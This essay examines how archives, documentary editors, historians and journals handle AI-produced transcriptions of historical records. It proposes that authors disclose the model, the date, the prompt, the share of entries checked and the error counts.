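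The National Archives counts a page as transcribed only once a volunteer has copied the machine's text, reviewed it against the record, edited it and saved it. If the text needs no corrections, the archive asks the volunteer to change a few line breaks to show that someone has reviewed it. These changes are weak evidence of review, since anyone can move a line break without reading the page. The archive does not formally review transcriptions afterwards, whereas the Library of Virginia reviews every one. In its *Citizen Contribution Policy*, the National Archives asks for a "good faith effort" at accuracy and does not mention AI.

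These rules are reasonable for the archive's main purpose, making records searchable, but they cause trouble when a historian quotes from the catalogue. According to the National Archives' *Get Started Transcribing*, the panel beside the image shows the username of whoever updated the text. A historian could easily take the username as a sign that a person had read every word.

Labelling machine text can also mislead people about its accuracy. *Volunteers Leverage OCR to Transcribe Library of Congress Digital Collections* (Algee, 2025) describes a button that lets volunteers start a page with OCR. The library used to label these pages "This transcription was started with OCR." In user testing, some volunteers saw the label on pages that people had already corrected and concluded that OCR was much more accurate than it is. The library removed the label. A label showing how much volunteers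 had changed might have been more informative.

The library also found that anonymous users were more likely to submit OCR text without editing it, so it now offers the button only to registered users. In one collection of mostly typed letters, pages with OCR text took an average of 1.38 saves, submissions and edits, compared with 2.68 for all pages. Algee thinks this is because the pages needed fewer passes. It could also mean that volunteers checked them less, and the averages are consistent with either explanation.

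FromThePage objects to volunteers using chatbots for more practical reasons. An archive that wants AI transcriptions can run its whole collection through a model automatically, so pasting in pages one at a time wastes the volunteer's effort and deprives the archive of a separate human reading to compare with the AI's.

### The dispute among documentary editors

Documentary editors publish the papers of historical figures, and scholars may use these editions for a century, mostly without seeing the manuscripts. Documentary editors are divided over AI, according to the editor of the Taylor and Fillmore letters, writing for American University. Some projects correct AI drafts, while the Taylor-Fillmore project has kept human transcribers. One person types each letter from an image and proofreads it, and then two editors proofread it in turn. The director settles any remaining doubts, and someone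 may travel to the archive to check the original.

The editor was awed by how well Gemini 3 Pro read one politician's terrible handwriting, but gives several reasons for keeping people involved. Readers can now get a nearly correct transcription from a chatbot at home, so an edition has to be better than that. Student interns learn to read cursive by transcribing it. A project that changed its methods whenever a better model came out could also end up with inconsistent volumes.

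Those who favour AI drafts point to how much nobody has transcribed. Staff at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln have hundreds of thousands of pages with descriptions but no transcriptions, and a budget that has shrunk almost every year for a decade. A model costs cents per page, and they would combine it with quality control by experts. *Epistemic Values, Reliability and Trust*, a paper for a 2026 conference on the history of science, contrasts the scholarly edition of Alexander von Humboldt's travel notebooks with the field diaries of the ornithologist Alfred Laubmann, which fill 6,381 pages. If someone read those pages four times, as the Taylor-Fillmore project would, at ten minutes a page, the work would take

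6,381 × 4 × 10 minutes ≈ 4,250 hours,

or more than two years of full-time work. Few institutions would pay for that, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect transcription of Laubmann is usually none.

Archives and editors want partly different things, since an archive may need text that people can search, while an edition has to provide text that they can quote. The Taylor-Fillmore editor suggests a compromise that treats the AI as "one more pair of (digital) eyes": Gemini produces the first draft, and every proofreading stage remains.

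That compromise has a hidden drawback, because typing the letter is the only stage at which someone reads it without another version in front of them. Having a person type the letter first and then comparing their version with Gemini's would avoid this. It would save no time, but the editor doesn't expect the compromise to save any either.

### Historians who urge caution, and one who urges adoption

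In autumn 2025 the University of Washington's history department asked a committee of faculty and students to consider AI in research and teaching. The *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) accepts that avoiding AI altogether is impossible, but warns against handing over transcription and translation. Historians get to know an archive by working with its documents for a long time, and the committee fears that those who skip this "low-level" work will never gain that expertise. Future historians might then lack the skills to check AI output.

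The committee calls language models "word guessing machines" that cannot make novel arguments, and this part of its case is outdated. But its worry about skills would remain even if models were excellent, because somebody would still have to recognise their errors.

The appendix, which covers each use of AI separately, is more permissive about transcription than the main text. It treats AI transcription as an extension of OCR and allows it, provided that scholars don't rely on the raw output. It says that turning text into tables may be legitimate, depending on how close the source already is to a table and how easily someone can check the result. It recommends against using AI to translate from a language the researcher doesn't know, because the researcher can't confirm the quality. The same test is sensible for transcription, so a historian who can't read a script should probably not quote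 an AI's reading of it without asking someone who can.

Henriot (2025), a historian of China, argues in *The AI-Augmented Research Process* that historians should adopt AI. Digitised newspapers, directories and archives already exceed what anyone can read closely, and the records of recent decades will be far larger, so Henriot expects that historians who don't learn to use computational tools will be unable to study them. Henriot still wants historians to verify any AI output manually, cite the model and version, and document how they processed their datasets.

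The demand for manual verification conflicts with the reason for using AI. A corpus too large to read is also too large to check line by line, so historians have to choose which parts to check. A rule requiring complete verification doesn't help them choose, and they may quietly ignore it. They would be more likely to follow a formally less strict rule that required them to check a random sample and report the result.

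The American Historical Association's *Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence in History Research and Publications* began a two-year term in 2025 and is due to propose guidelines or professional standards. It does not appear to have published any yet. The association's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025) cover only teaching.

### What journals require

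Many journals seem to have written their AI rules out of concern about AI-written prose. The American Archivist's *Generative AI in Academic Publishing* (2024) explains that the journal's editors began discussing the subject after learning that authors had used tools such as ChatGPT in submissions to its reviews section. Such rules can fit transcription and extraction poorly.

Eolas (2026), a journal of medieval Irish studies, bans AI even for proofreading an article but accepts it for processing data, and gives Transkribus as an example. Authors must explain what the tool did to their data, whether others could repeat the method and how the AI affected their conclusions. The last requirement is especially useful because a misread name may affect one argument but not another. Authors who use AI translation must also verify it with a native speaker or fellow expert and declare that they did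 so.

The Modern Humanities Research Association (MHRA) is stricter. It bars authors from using AI for "any generation, correction, cleaning, or editing of data", which seems to rule out extracting a table from a ledger. Its examples don't include transcribing a manuscript, so an author would have to ask whether that is allowed. Authors also may not rely on an AI answer without checking its sources, or cite a work that an AI search suggested unless they have read it.

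The Maryland Genealogical Society's *MGS Journal Policy on Use of AI* allows AI transcription and data extraction but requires authors to verify all transcriptions. The Open Library of Humanities' *AI Policy* notes that authors with disabilities may need AI for dictation and transcription, which is a good argument against an outright ban. The American Historical Review's *Article Submission* page does not mention AI, though its publisher's rules may apply to authors.

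Journals also differ in what their readers see. The history journal Early American Studies (2026) requires authors to name the tools and prompts in a citation wherever they used AI, so a reader who doubts a quotation can see that a model transcribed it. The American Journal of Archaeology's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requires a footnote when authors use AI to process data. *On Crafting a Policy* (2026) sets out the rules that *RBM*, a journal about rare books and manuscripts, applies from its autumn 2026 issue. Authors tell the editor which tool they used, when and why, and should explain how they verified its output and corrected errors. The published note may say only that the authors "applied generative AI tools in drafting this article". Authors also describe substantial uses in the methodology, but they don't have to repeat there how they checked the output.

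### Why responsibility is not enough

Nearly all these policies hold the author responsible for accuracy, but that doesn't make anyone look for errors. Reviewers rarely have the source manuscript, and a plausible misreading gives them no reason to request it, so an author who doesn't check a transcription runs little risk of being found out. There is also some evidence that feeling responsible can lead people to rely more on an algorithm.

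*Early American Studies* treats failure to disclose AI use as a breach of publication ethics and may withdraw the manuscript, even after accepting it. It has no comparable penalty for authors who disclose AI use but never check the output. The journal also "generally discourages" AI, partly because of its environmental impact, so authors may fear that disclosure will count against them. Because a corrected AI transcription looks much like a human one, the journal depends on authors to disclose AI use.

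Systematic reviewers have gone further. In November 2025 an initiative called RAISE (Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis) published recommendations that Cochrane, a leading producer of medical reviews, and its partners endorse. Under these recommendations, reviewers remain responsible for every AI-assisted step, including the decision to use AI, and should document their methods, validate the output and keep monitoring the tool. A health economics checklist published the same month covers ten areas, including accuracy, factual verification and reproducibility.

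Asking researchers to validate AI extractions is better than only holding them responsible for errors, because validation produces a result that others can inspect. It is easier to ask this of systematic reviewers, who already describe how they extracted their data, than of historians, whose footnotes usually give a box and folder but not who transcribed the letter. But the field has not agreed on what level of AI performance is acceptable, and a well-documented extraction can still contain many errors.

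### What a reader needs to know

A useful rule would ask for something that an author can supply only by looking at the source. "Did you check the output?" invites a yes. "How many errors did you find in how many entries?" is hard to answer honestly without checking some. For a table of wages from a ledger, the answer could fit in a footnote:

> Gemini 3 Pro extracted 5,000 entries in March 2026. The author read 400 random entries from the page images before seeing the model's output. Eight of the 400 were wrong or missing in that output, five of them surnames. The author corrected these and checked every entry quoted. The prompt, uncorrected table and page links are in the appendix.

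The model's name and the date both matter because models differ greatly on the same page and a product can change within months. The prompt shows whether the model was allowed to leave a word unread. The share of entries checked and the method of checking show whether the eight errors came from a fair sample or from entries that looked odd. The link lets a sceptical reader open the page.

No single policy requires all of this:

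| | Early American Studies | *RBM* | University of Washington committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool or model** | Required | Required | Recommended for archive searches |
| **Date of use** | Stage of research only | Required | No |
| **Prompt** | Required | Editor may ask for transcripts | No |
| **Share checked** | No | No | Recommended, as "extent of validation" |
| **Method of checking** | No | Recommended | Not specified |
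| **Errors found** | No | How the author corrected them | Error rate recommended |
| **Link to the image** | No | No | No |

The Washington committee, the most sceptical of the three, wants scholars to publish the extent of their validation and the error rate with any transcribed dataset, and to state what the transcription leaves out, such as physical features of the manuscript. These are recommendations to one department, and authors can publish without following them.

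The missing link is perhaps the easiest problem to fix. The National Archives already recommends, in a rule unrelated to AI, that citations of digitised records include a web address for the catalogue description. That address leads to the whole record, which may contain hundreds of pages. When someone reports an error in the catalogue, the archive asks for the address of the exact page, and a footnote to an AI reading could include that address too. For an undigitised letter, the author could deposit a photograph if the archive allows it.

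A historian who quotes one sentence and has compared it with the manuscript needs only a short note saying so. Someone who counts 5,000 entries needs a longer one, because readers have no other way of knowing how many of those entries anybody has read.
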